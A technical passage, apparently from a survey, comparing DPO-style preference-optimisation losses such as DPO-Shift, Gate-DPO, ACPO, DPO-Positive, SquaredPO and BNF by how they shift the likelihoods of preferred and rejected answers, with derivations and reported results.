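| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | standard | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | long | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | standard | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | long | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | standard | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | long | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

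(The SimPO rows come from full-parameter training, and the others from training LoRA adapters.)

DPO stayed far from collapse even with long training. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent collapse, so Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to its low demand rather than its reference model. SimPO collapsed only when they trained a base model with it for a long time. With its authors' settings and SFT model, SimPO improved the answers at first and made them worse with long training, but did not collapse.

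Demand doesn't fully explain when the dose passes 1. SimPO's dose rose above 1 at a demand of 2.4, far below the 17.5 nats by which the base model typically preferred its top token. Li and colleagues also trained DPO with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003. At that value its demand is about 92 nats per token, more than twice that of the collapsing loss, yet the dose never passed 1. Summing token log-likelihoods instead of averaging them may therefore protect DPO in a way that demand doesn't capture. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single run each.

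Across 17 runs with Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out answers more accurately tended to write worse answers according to the reward model, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Ranking accuracy depends only on differences between scores, so, like the loss, it does not reflect a fall in likelihood shared by the preferred and rejected answers.

### Likely tokens or unlikely ones?

The squeezing effect predicts that the lost probability goes to the token that was already most likely, while the common-mode offset predicts the opposite. In the collapses that Li and colleagues studied, it typically went to tokens that started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, which makes them at least 24 million times less likely. Under the squeezing formula, pushing down another token would normally make such rare tokens even less likely.

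The two accounts can both be right, because they describe different changes. Ren and Sutherland derive squeezing for a fixed hidden state, while the offset is a movement of the hidden state that builds up over many steps. The embedding analysis of Razin and colleagues also relies on the hidden state moving, but in the direction that separates two particular answers. In that analysis, a token gains probability if its row in the final matrix points in that direction, however likely it was before.

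Li and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability went to the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position of the rejected answers. The share was 77% with DPO and 2% with the per-token ranking loss. With SimPO, it was 4% to 10% in standard training from Llama-2 and 67% when training started from the SFT model. In the Llama-2 runs, most of SimPO's lost probability spread thinly over rare tokens, and the samples became strings of unrelated words.

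For DPO at ordinary settings, the squeezing account better describes where the lost probability goes. This can be a concern, because the most likely alternative to a refusal may be an answer that complies with the request.

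## Can the rejected answer get its own weight?

DPO pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight, but often both likelihoods fall. Avoiding this requires the ratio of the upward weight to the downward weight, $d_w/d_l$, to lie in a band that depends on the two score vectors. Several losses keep DPO's comparison between the two answers but change this ratio by weakening the downward push or strengthening the upward one.

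We can compare them on a pair from the discussion of falling likelihoods. Its score vectors have lengths 1 (preferred) and 1.5 (rejected) and a cosine of 0.8, so its band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. Below, $\Delta_w = z_w - z_w^{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\Delta_l = z_l - z_l^{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the start of training, so the margin is $m = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$.

### DPO-Shift

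The simplest change is to multiply the rejected answer's term by a constant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - f\Delta_l)\big), \qquad d_w = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w - f\Delta_l)\big), \qquad d_l = f\,d_w.$$

The ratio of the weights is $1/f$ for every pair. The table gives the resulting rates for the example pair, with $d_w$ set to 1.

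| $f$ | $d_w/d_l$ | Rate of $z_w$ | Rate of $z_l$ | Rate of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.20 | −1.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.14 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.40 | +0.08 | 0.33 |

The preferred answer does better as $f$ falls, but the margin grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. For a small step from the same starting point, replacing DPO with DPO-Shift changes the two rates by

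$$(1-f)\,d_w\; s_w\cdot s_l \;\text{ for } z_w, \qquad (1-f)\,d_w\left(s_w\cdot s_l - \lVert s_l\rVert^2\right) \;\text{ for } m.$$

The first expression is positive when the score vectors point in similar directions. The second is negative unless the preferred answer's score vector is long and closely aligned with the rejected one's. Using Llama-3-8B after SFT, Yang and colleagues found that the first was positive for 71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs and the second was negative for 82%. Their averages imply that, at the start of training, each nat gained by the preferred answers means giving up about four nats of margin.

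The factor also makes the loss sensitive to the common level of the two log-likelihoods. At $f = 0.95$, raising both by 20 nats lowers the loss only as much as one extra nat of margin would. With $f$ above 1, the loss instead falls when both answers become less likely by the same amount. This may explain why Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text when Yang and colleagues trained it with $f$ at only 1.05.

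Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B were trained for one pass through UltraFeedback and tested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. A judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including some in which $f$ rose or fell during training. Seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, but no constant $f$ beat it with Qwen. Differences of 0.2 points on 80 questions could easily be noise, especially when researchers pick the best of 16 settings afterwards. The drop at $f = 0.5$ is larger and appears in both models, so weakening the downward push too much seems to harm the answers.

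The effect on likelihood is much clearer. On held-out preferred answers, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$. This means the answers were more probable after DPO-Shift, by about 1.4 nats per token. The share of held-out pairs with a positive margin barely changed.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and the log-likelihood of the preferred answers fell by 10.6 nats with DPO-Shift and 11.9 with DPO. The margin was slightly larger with DPO-Shift (14.8 nats against 14.5), so the trade-off did not appear. Their model was about 20 times smaller and they trained for five or six passes instead of one, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

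### Gate-DPO

A constant $f$ treats all rejected answers alike, although the squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer's tokens are already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi therefore make the factor depend on the rejected answer's current probability. Let $p_l$ be the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Their gate is

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(p_l - 0.1)\big),$$

and it replaces $f$ in the DPO-Shift formula, so $d_l = g\,d_w$. The program treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. At $p_l = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and the update is nearly the same as DPO's. At 0.1 the gate is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never drops below 0.007.

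The gate can act from the first step, when every margin is zero and DPO pushes all rejected answers down equally hard. It would remove most of the push on an answer to which the policy already assigns a very low probability.

A second version of the gate depends on the answer's least likely tokens instead of its average. It uses the token probability at the 10th percentile, with a threshold of 0.005. Because the threshold is so close to zero, this gate never falls below 0.44 and the ratio $d_w/d_l$ never exceeds 2.3. With the first version, the ratio can reach about 150, far above the band for most pairs.

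The table shows changes in log-likelihood, in nats, for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. Cal-DPO is a DPO variant that also pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. "Unrelated" refers to answers that have nothing to do with the pair.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
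| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, average | 8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO stopped the preferred answers from losing probability and protected unrelated text, but it also cut the margin by about 40%. IPO reached the same margin while the preferred answers lost only 1 nat, even though its original form gives both answers equal weight. So in this experiment, most of the improvement over DPO could have come from a tighter constraint function. Gating improved on IPO by about 2 nats for the preferred answers and 4 to 6 nats for unrelated text.

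Mouiche and Bahi also added the gate to IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift, and the preferred answers gained probability in each case. They report that judge models consistently favoured the gated models' answers across different models and losses. The gate's threshold may need tuning for each model and dataset. When they combined the gate with a longer SFT stage and lowered the threshold to 0.03, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the log-likelihood of the preferred answers fell by 5.4 nats.

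### ACPO

Asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO) uses the ordinary DPO loss until the preferred and rejected answers have separated by a set amount. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *ACPO* for models that take images as well as text. Preferred and rejected descriptions of the same picture often share many correct words. They argue that DPO makes the model less confident of those words, so the model relies more on what usually appears in text than on what is in the picture.

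Let $T = \delta(n_w + n_l)$ be a target that grows with the combined length of the two answers, where $\delta$ is a small constant. The factor on the rejected answer is

$$a = \frac{\beta\Delta_w - T}{\beta\Delta_l}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1},$$

with $d_w = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w - a\Delta_l)\big)$ and $d_l = a\,d_w$. As in Gate-DPO, the program treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

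When the rejected answer has lost probability, as it normally does, and $\beta m$ is below $T$, the unrestricted value of $a$ is above 1. The limit then sets $a$ to 1, which makes the update exactly DPO's, so the preferred answer has no extra protection. For the example pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and $T = 3$, this continues until the margin reaches 30 nats, by which time the preferred answer has lost about 7 nats.

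Beyond the target, $a$ drops below 1. Substituting it into the loss gives $\beta(\Delta_w - a\Delta_l) = T$, so the sigmoid stays at $\sigma(-T)$ however far the pair separates, and the upward push on the preferred answer stops shrinking. If $\beta\Delta_w$ rises above $T$, $a$ becomes zero and the downward push on the rejected answer ends.

The right value of $\delta$ depends on $\beta$. Huang and colleagues describe $\delta = 0.1$ as requiring an average advantage of 0.1 nats per token, but their reward already includes the factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two 200-token answers, the target is $T = 40$, or a margin of 400 nats. Training would rarely reach that margin, so ACPO would behave like DPO throughout.

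Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 320,000 preference pairs. They report that ACPO reversed the fall in the preferred answers' reward and generally beat the other losses on tests of hallucination and general ability. The preference data is proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. They also describe the DPO-Shift baseline as adding a fixed offset to the margin, but DPO-Shift actually multiplies the rejected term. An offset leaves the weights on the preferred and rejected answers equal, so if they implemented the baseline as described, they did not compare ACPO with DPO-Shift.

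### Reward calibration

DPO-Shift, Gate-DPO and ACPO all choose the ratio without looking at the score vectors that determine the band. Chen and colleagues measure the lengths of those vectors during training and aim for the middle of the band, $r^* = \lVert s_l\rVert/\lVert s_w\rVert$. Their method, reward calibration, can wrap any loss with two positive weights. If the loss has the ratio $r = d_w/d_l$, calibration changes the weights to

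$$d_w' = d_w\sqrt{r^*/r}, \qquad d_l' = d_l\sqrt{r/r^*}.$$

The new ratio equals $r^*$. The loss keeps the same value because the program rescales only the gradients. For the example pair under DPO, the preferred weight rises by 22% and the rejected weight falls by 18%. The preferred answer then gains probability instead of losing it, and the margin grows at 72% of DPO's rate.

Calculating both score vectors in full would take a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues use only the gradients of the output layer or the last adapter layers. On Mistral-7B, these gave a band similar to that from the full gradients. The researchers also smooth the measured ratios over many training steps. This makes training more stable, but the ratio each pair gets is then suited to the recent average and may lie outside that pair's own band. Training took 11.4 hours instead of 11 on Mistral-7B and 59 minutes instead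 of 50 on Pythia-410M.

In the likelihood plots, calibration mostly works as intended. With Pythia-2.8B, the ratio moved towards the middle of the band under both DPO and CPO, and training more often reached the state in which only the rejected answer's likelihood falls.

On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.26 to 36.44. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), BBH (hard reasoning tasks), ARC (school science questions), MUSR (reasoning about long stories), MATH and GSM8K. DDRO, also in the table, is a loss with separate terms for the preferred and rejected answers.

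| Run | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | MUSR | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 41.53 | 2.93 | 37.60 | 24.26 |
| DPO, calibrated | 30.31 | 44.83 | 60.92 | 41.67 | 2.70 | 38.21 | 36.44 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 35.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.53 |
| DDRO, calibrated | 30.26 | 44.78 | 60.84 | 41.40 | 2.63 | 38.13 | 36.34 |
| SimPO | 30.28 | 44.65 | 60.92 | 41.80 | 2.80 | 37.68 | 36.36 |

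The DDRO run without calibration clearly failed, since it solved no mathematical problems. DPO without calibration has exactly the same scores on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC, and two working models would almost never match to two decimal places on three tests. The scores would match if the test software picked the same option for every question in both runs, for example because the models' log-likelihoods were not valid numbers. Both runs scored 22.70 on ARC, which is about what that would produce, since most ARC questions have four options.

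But the DPO model didn't fail on the other three tests, MUSR, MATH and GSM8K. It solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as every other working model in the comparison, and a broken model could not do that. The three low scores may therefore come from a fault during testing, or the row may combine results from different checkpoints. In either case, the 12-point rise doesn't measure the effect of calibration. On the three tests the DPO model didn't fail, calibration raised its average from 27.35 to 27.53, well within the margin of error.

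Calibration also made a small difference in other results. On Mistral-7B, it changed the average by at most 0.4 points for the five losses that had not failed. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.5 points, and the largest gain for any loss was 1.3 points.

The evidence of a benefit is better for Pythia-2.8B. DPO's ARC score rose from 34.0 to 37.1, and it stayed between 37.5 and 38.3 in a separate check with five amounts of smoothing. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The calibrated DPO model also had a win rate of about 70% against the baseline on AlpacaEval 2. Chen and colleagues used a much higher learning rate for this model than for the others ($10^{-4}$, compared with $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral-7B), so DPO may have had more displacement to repair.

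### Anchor terms

Instead of weakening the downward push, a loss can add an upward one. SLiC-HF and CPO both do this with an SFT term on one answer, and developers often add the same term to DPO. If the anchor answer is the preferred one, its weight becomes $d_w = d_l + \lambda$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{d_l}.$$

The ratio rises throughout training because $d_l$ shrinks as the pair separates, while $\lambda$ does not. For the example pair under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, averaging the anchor term over 200 tokens gives $\lambda = 0.005$. The ratio starts at 1.1, below the band, and the preferred answer still loses probability at first. The ratio enters the band when the margin reaches 11 nats and leaves it at 28, after which both answers become more likely. At about 44 nats, the anchor raises the rejected answer as fast as the preferred one, and the margin stops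 growing.

So a constant anchor tends to be too weak early and too strong later. With SLiC-HF the change is sudden, because $d_l$ drops from 1 to 0 when the gap reaches its threshold. An anchor can also limit the margin if raising the preferred answer's likelihood raises the rejected answer's even faster, as happens in the example.

### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive adds an upward push only when the preferred answer needs it. Pal and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Smaug* with the loss

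$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta_w)\big]\Big).$$

While the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Once it drops below that level, the weights become

$$d_l = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m + \lambda\Delta_w)\big), \qquad d_w = (1+\lambda)\,d_l.$$

Lowering the preferred answer's log-likelihood by one nat now reduces the margin by $\lambda$ nats. The policy can't reach a low loss by lowering both answers' log-likelihoods unless the rejected answer's falls many times further.

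Pal and colleagues designed the penalty for pairs of nearly identical solutions. In these pairs, the correct solution can lose more likelihood on the closing words it shares with the wrong solution than it gains on the token that differs.

We can work out what ratio would prevent this for "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7" with five shared closing words, using the earlier probabilities (0.8 and 0.05 for the two digits, 0.9 and 0.6 for each closing word). If one other digit has the remaining 0.15, the correct solution's log-likelihood changes at the rate

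$$0.165\,d_w - 0.215\,d_l.$$

Under DPO the result is $-0.05C$, a slow fall. The correct solution's likelihood stops falling once $d_w$ is 1.3 times $d_l$, and the wrong one's keeps falling until the ratio reaches about 15. DPO-Positive with $\lambda = 5$ has a ratio of 6 when its penalty is active, well within this range. With $\lambda = 50$, both likelihoods would rise until the correct solution was back at its starting likelihood, and then the penalty would switch off. The preferred answer would therefore stay near its starting likelihood, whereas with a constant anchor it can keep rising indefinitely.

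In the DPO-Positive paper's experiments, DPO lowered the likelihood of preferred answers when the two answers in each pair were nearly identical, and DPO-Positive prevented this. DPO-Positive also did better than DPO on datasets in which the two answers differed more. Smaug-72B, which was trained with DPO-Positive, was the first open model to average above 80% on Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. That score also depends on the base model and the training data, so it is weak evidence of the loss's own effect.

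The drawback is that the penalty discourages every fall in the preferred answer's likelihood, including harmless falls and those where the preferred answer was only the better of two mediocre samples.

### What the factors do to the size of the push

Changing the ratio often also changes how long training keeps moving the two likelihoods. Suppose the example pair has reached a margin of 50 nats, with the preferred answer down by 12 and the rejected one by 62. The table gives the weights at that point, divided by $\beta$, for $\beta = 0.1$. On this scale, all the losses except the anchored one and calibrated DPO start with a preferred weight of 0.5. For Gate-DPO, I assume the rejected answer's average token probability has dropped to the threshold of 0.1.

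| Loss | Setting | $d_w/\beta$ | $d_l/\beta$ | Ratio | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 1 | both fall |
| DPO-Shift | $f = 0.75$ | 0.031 | 0.023 | 1.33 | only the rejected answer falls |
| Gate-DPO | $g = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.065 | 2 | both rise |
| ACPO | $T = 3$ | 0.047 | 0.032 | 1.48 | only the rejected answer falls |
| DPO, calibrated | $r^* = 1.5$ | 0.0082 | 0.0055 | 1.5 | only the rejected answer falls |
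| DPO with an anchor | $\lambda = 0.005$ | 0.057 | 0.0067 | 8.5 | both rise |
| DPO-Positive | $\lambda = 5$ | 4.4 | 0.73 | 6 | both rise |

DPO-Shift, Gate-DPO and ACPO all multiply the rejected answer's term by a factor below 1, yet here they push that answer down three to ten times as hard as DPO does. The factor makes the pair look less separated, so the sigmoid has faded much less. Mouiche and Bahi measured this delay in training and found that the gate slowed the fading in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset they tested. They count this as a benefit because the preferred answer keeps receiving a useful push. But slower fading also weakens the constraint function, so limiting drift depends more on the ratio.

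### An anchored run that still lost ability

Holding up the preferred answers does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised version of DPO and an anchor term (this is not the Yuan whose team described gradient entanglement). The loss applies DPO's sigmoid to $v$, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' average changes per token. Its weights are

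$$d_w = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-v) + \lambda}{n_w}, \qquad d_l = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-v)}{n_l},$$

with both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set to 0.5. For answers of equal length, the ratio is 3 at the start and about 1,100 at $v = 7$, roughly where training ended.

The anchor appears to have done its job. Averaged over eight runs, the preferred answers' log-likelihood stayed within about 0.07 nats per token of its starting value at every checkpoint. The rejected answers lost 14.2 nats per token, so almost all of the separation came from their fall. (These figures are for the compressed 4-bit model used in training. With the same adapters on the uncompressed model, the rejected answers had lost about 6 nats per token.)

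Yuan tested three tasks involving financial filings, with 160 questions each, and set the criteria for success before running six of the eight runs.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in the correct answer's log-likelihood (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | 0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | 1.04 |
| Choosing one of five labels for a question | 93.8% | 63.6% | 1.47 |

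Scores on the label task fell by 30 points on average, and by 17 to 45 points in individual runs. About a quarter of the drop came in the first 20 of the 180 training steps. Scores fell fastest later, as $v$ grew from 1 to 3. At that point, a fifth of the outputs were labels that did not exist, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invented labels then became less common, but the model increasingly chose the wrong valid label.

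The last column of the table helps explain how this can happen with an anchor in place. An anchor holds up the likelihood of the preferred answers in the training data, but none of those answers was a label of this kind, so the correct labels still lost probability. Li and colleagues also found that, with an anchor alone, most of the lost probability still went to one rare token.

Yuan did not run the same training without the anchor, so the experiment cannot show whether the anchor reduced the damage, had no effect or made it worse. It could plausibly have made the damage worse, because about two-thirds of the preferred answers were analytical prose of around 200 words, and training the model to write more of it could interfere with one-label answers. The study also covers only one small model, adapters on 8 of its 32 layers, and synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart.

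### AlphaPO

Another way to separate the weights is to change how an answer's probability becomes a reward. Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this for SimPO in *AlphaPO*. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. SimPO's reward is $\beta\log p$, and AlphaPO replaces it with

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - p^{-\alpha}\right),$$

which approaches SimPO's reward as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Differentiating with respect to each log-likelihood gives the ratio

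$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{n_l}{n_w}\left(\frac{p_l}{p_w}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For two answers of equal length with $p_w = 0.5$ and $p_l = 0.4$, the ratio of the preferred answer's weight to the rejected answer's is 1 under SimPO, 1.25 at $\alpha = -1$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 1$. A negative $\alpha$ thus gives the preferred answer more weight here, and it reduces the rejected answer's weight as that answer becomes unlikely, much like a gate.

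A positive $\alpha$ shifts the ratio the wrong way, but it makes the push fade sooner. The difference between the two rewards is $0.22\beta$ under SimPO and $0.5\beta$ at $\alpha = 1$, so the sigmoid flattens at a smaller gap between the likelihoods. A positive $\alpha$ can therefore still limit displacement by limiting that gap. Gupta and colleagues report that AlphaPO achieved a relative improvement of about 7% to 10% over SimPO on the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

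### SquaredPO

SquaredPO also changes the reward's shape, but it derives the new shape from the penalty for leaving the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from the objective behind DPO and replace the KL divergence with a more general measure:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

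The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, meaning its curve never bends downward. Pipano and colleagues show that a DPO-style loss can exist without this condition. For well-behaved functions, the slope $f'(t)$ must instead go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every answer some probability. The loss is then DPO's with $f'(t)$ in place of $\log t$.

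Their argument about displacement relies on a weakness of such losses. Training uses only the answers in the dataset, usually two per prompt. The loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible answer or only those in the dataset. Suppose it covers only those in the dataset, and some other answer has a reward at least as high as theirs. If $c$, the point at which $f$ is lowest, is at most 1, then the best policy gives each answer in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability.

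For the KL divergence, $c = 1/e$, so both answers must lose at least one nat. To avoid this loss, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that the condition is necessary, but whether it is sufficient remains open. A minimum loss of one nat is small next to the falls of 10 nats or more that researchers have measured with DPO, so the argument explains the direction of displacement better than its size.

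SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1. In log-likelihoods, the loss and its weights are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta q), \qquad q = \Delta_w e^{-\Delta_w} - \Delta_l e^{-\Delta_l},$$

$$d_w = \beta(1-\Delta_w)e^{-\Delta_w}\,\sigma(-\beta q), \qquad d_l = \beta(1-\Delta_l)e^{-\Delta_l}\,\sigma(-\beta q).$$

Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each answer. When the preferred answer loses probability, its $\beta$ grows, which they expect to raise its probability again. But the rejected answer's $\beta$ grows too, usually faster because that answer's log-probability has fallen further. If the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 1 nat and the rejected answer's by 3, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is only 0.07, far below DPO's.

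The loss can improve when both answers become less likely. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the loss is 0.63 when the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers change by −1 and −2 nats. If both fall by another 2 nats, the margin is still 1 nat, but the loss drops to 0.19. So meeting the condition on $f$ does not remove the incentive to lower both likelihoods.

The abrupt end of the push limits the drift. If the preferred answer's log-likelihood stays fixed while the rejected one's falls, the downward push grows to more than 50 times its initial strength after a fall of 3 to 4 nats. It returns to about its initial strength by 5 nats and is practically zero by 6. With the same $\beta$, DPO would keep pushing for hundreds of nats. SquaredPO also keeps the preferred answer's likelihood from rising far above its value under the reference model, because $d_w$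 becomes negative once that answer has gained more than one nat.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries. SquaredPO still lowered the probability of the preferred answers, but much less than DPO did. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability during the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's. It includes χPO, which adds a squared penalty to the KL divergence.

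| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Longer training made DPO much worse but not SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO barely improved on the original model, and after one pass over the training data its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were almost the same as DPO's. One would expect this from a loss that keeps the log-likelihoods of whole answers within a few nats of their starting values. $\beta$ was not tuned for SquaredPO, and a smaller value would let the two likelihoods separate further before the loss stops pushing them apart. The gain would be modest, because the loss is exponential and dividing $\beta$ by ten adds only about 2 nats.

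## Can training work without the pairwise constraint?

DPO-Shift, Gate-DPO and the other reweighted losses still compare two answers to the same prompt. Another group limits each answer's update by that answer's own likelihood. These losses can train on single answers labelled good or bad, such as chatbot replies that users rated thumbs up or down. In the unconstrained loss, the downward push on a rejected answer never fades, and these losses still have to deal with that problem.

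### The BNF loss

Mao and colleagues designed the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss to train without the pairwise constraint. Like SFT, it pushes a token's probability up less strongly as that probability rises, but it also pushes a token's probability down less strongly as that probability falls.

At each position, SFT compares the policy's probabilities with a target distribution that puts everything on the answer's own token. BNF uses a target that changes during training. If the policy gives the answer's token probability $p$ and the reference model gives it $p^{\mathrm{ref}}$, the target for that token is

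$$f = \min\left(\frac{p}{p^{\mathrm{ref}}},\, 1\right).$$

The other tokens share the remaining $1-f$ in proportion to their current probabilities, so token $j$ gets $f_j = (1-f)\,p_j/(1-p)$. For an answer with $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BNF}} = -\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j f_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

where $i$ runs over positions, $j$ runs over the vocabulary, and $c$ is $1$ for a preferred answer and $-1$ for a rejected one. The program recalculates the target at every step but treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient (a "stopped gradient"). The derivative with respect to a logit is then the policy's probability minus the target, multiplied by $c/n$. For the answer's own token, its size is

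$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BNF}}}{\partial a}\right| = \frac1n \times \begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1-p^{\mathrm{ref}}}{p^{\mathrm{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p^{\mathrm{ref}}, \\[2mm] 1-p & \text{if } p \ge p^{\mathrm{ref}}. \end{cases}$$

This is largest when the policy matches the reference model, as it does at the start of training. It falls linearly on either side of that point, reaching zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

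The table follows a rejected token with a reference probability of 0.5 and leaves out the division by $n$.

| Policy probability | BNF target | BNF push | Unconstrained push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a probability of 0.05, the unconstrained loss pushes the token down 19 times as hard as BNF does. In a model with a two-token vocabulary whose only parameters are the two logits, trained with very small steps, BNF takes about 5 times as long as the unconstrained loss to bring the token from 0.5 to 0.05, and about 127 times as long to bring it from 0.5 to 0.001. Under BNF, the log-probability keeps falling, but each further halving of the probability takes about twice as long as the last.

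The straight line depends on sharing out the remaining $1-f$ among the other tokens. If their target were zero, the push below the reference would be $p(1-p)/p^{\mathrm{ref}}$, a parabola that peaks at $p = 0.5$. A rejected token with a reference probability of 0.9 would start with a push of 0.10, which would grow to 0.28 as its probability dropped to 0.5. With the full target, the push falls to 0.06 over the same drop.

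### A constraint function for each token

BNF fits the same framework as the pairwise losses, with one change. Dividing its logit derivatives by those of the plain log-likelihood gives the same factor for every token in the vocabulary:

$$C = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p/(1-p)}{p^{\mathrm{ref}}/(1-p^{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

This factor is the token's current odds divided by its odds under the reference model, capped at 1. Each position in an answer has its own constraint function, whereas DPO has one for the whole pair.

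That removes the difficulty of choosing one $\beta$ for all pairs. Under BNF, the push on any rejected token drops to a tenth of its initial strength once the token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, a drop of 2.3 nats. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ needs a margin of 29 nats for the same reduction, however few tokens differ between the two responses. This may be why DPO collapsed on the purely mathematical dataset and BNF did not, although that experiment did not isolate the cause.

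BNF has weaknesses too. Every factor is 1 at the start of training, so the first step is the same as with the unconstrained loss averaged over tokens. For two answers of equal length, DPO's first step has the same direction, and the preferred answer can lose probability just as with DPO. A rejected token with a reference probability of 0.001 starts with a push of 0.999, which is when squeezing is strongest.

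The factor also applies to preferred tokens that have lost probability. If one falls from 0.5 to 0.05, BNF pushes it up with a strength of 0.05, while SFT would use 0.95. Mao and colleagues regard samples whose probability has dropped this far as outdated and deliberately reduce their weight. That makes sense for rejected answers, but it means BNF does little to restore the probability of a preferred answer after other updates have lowered it.

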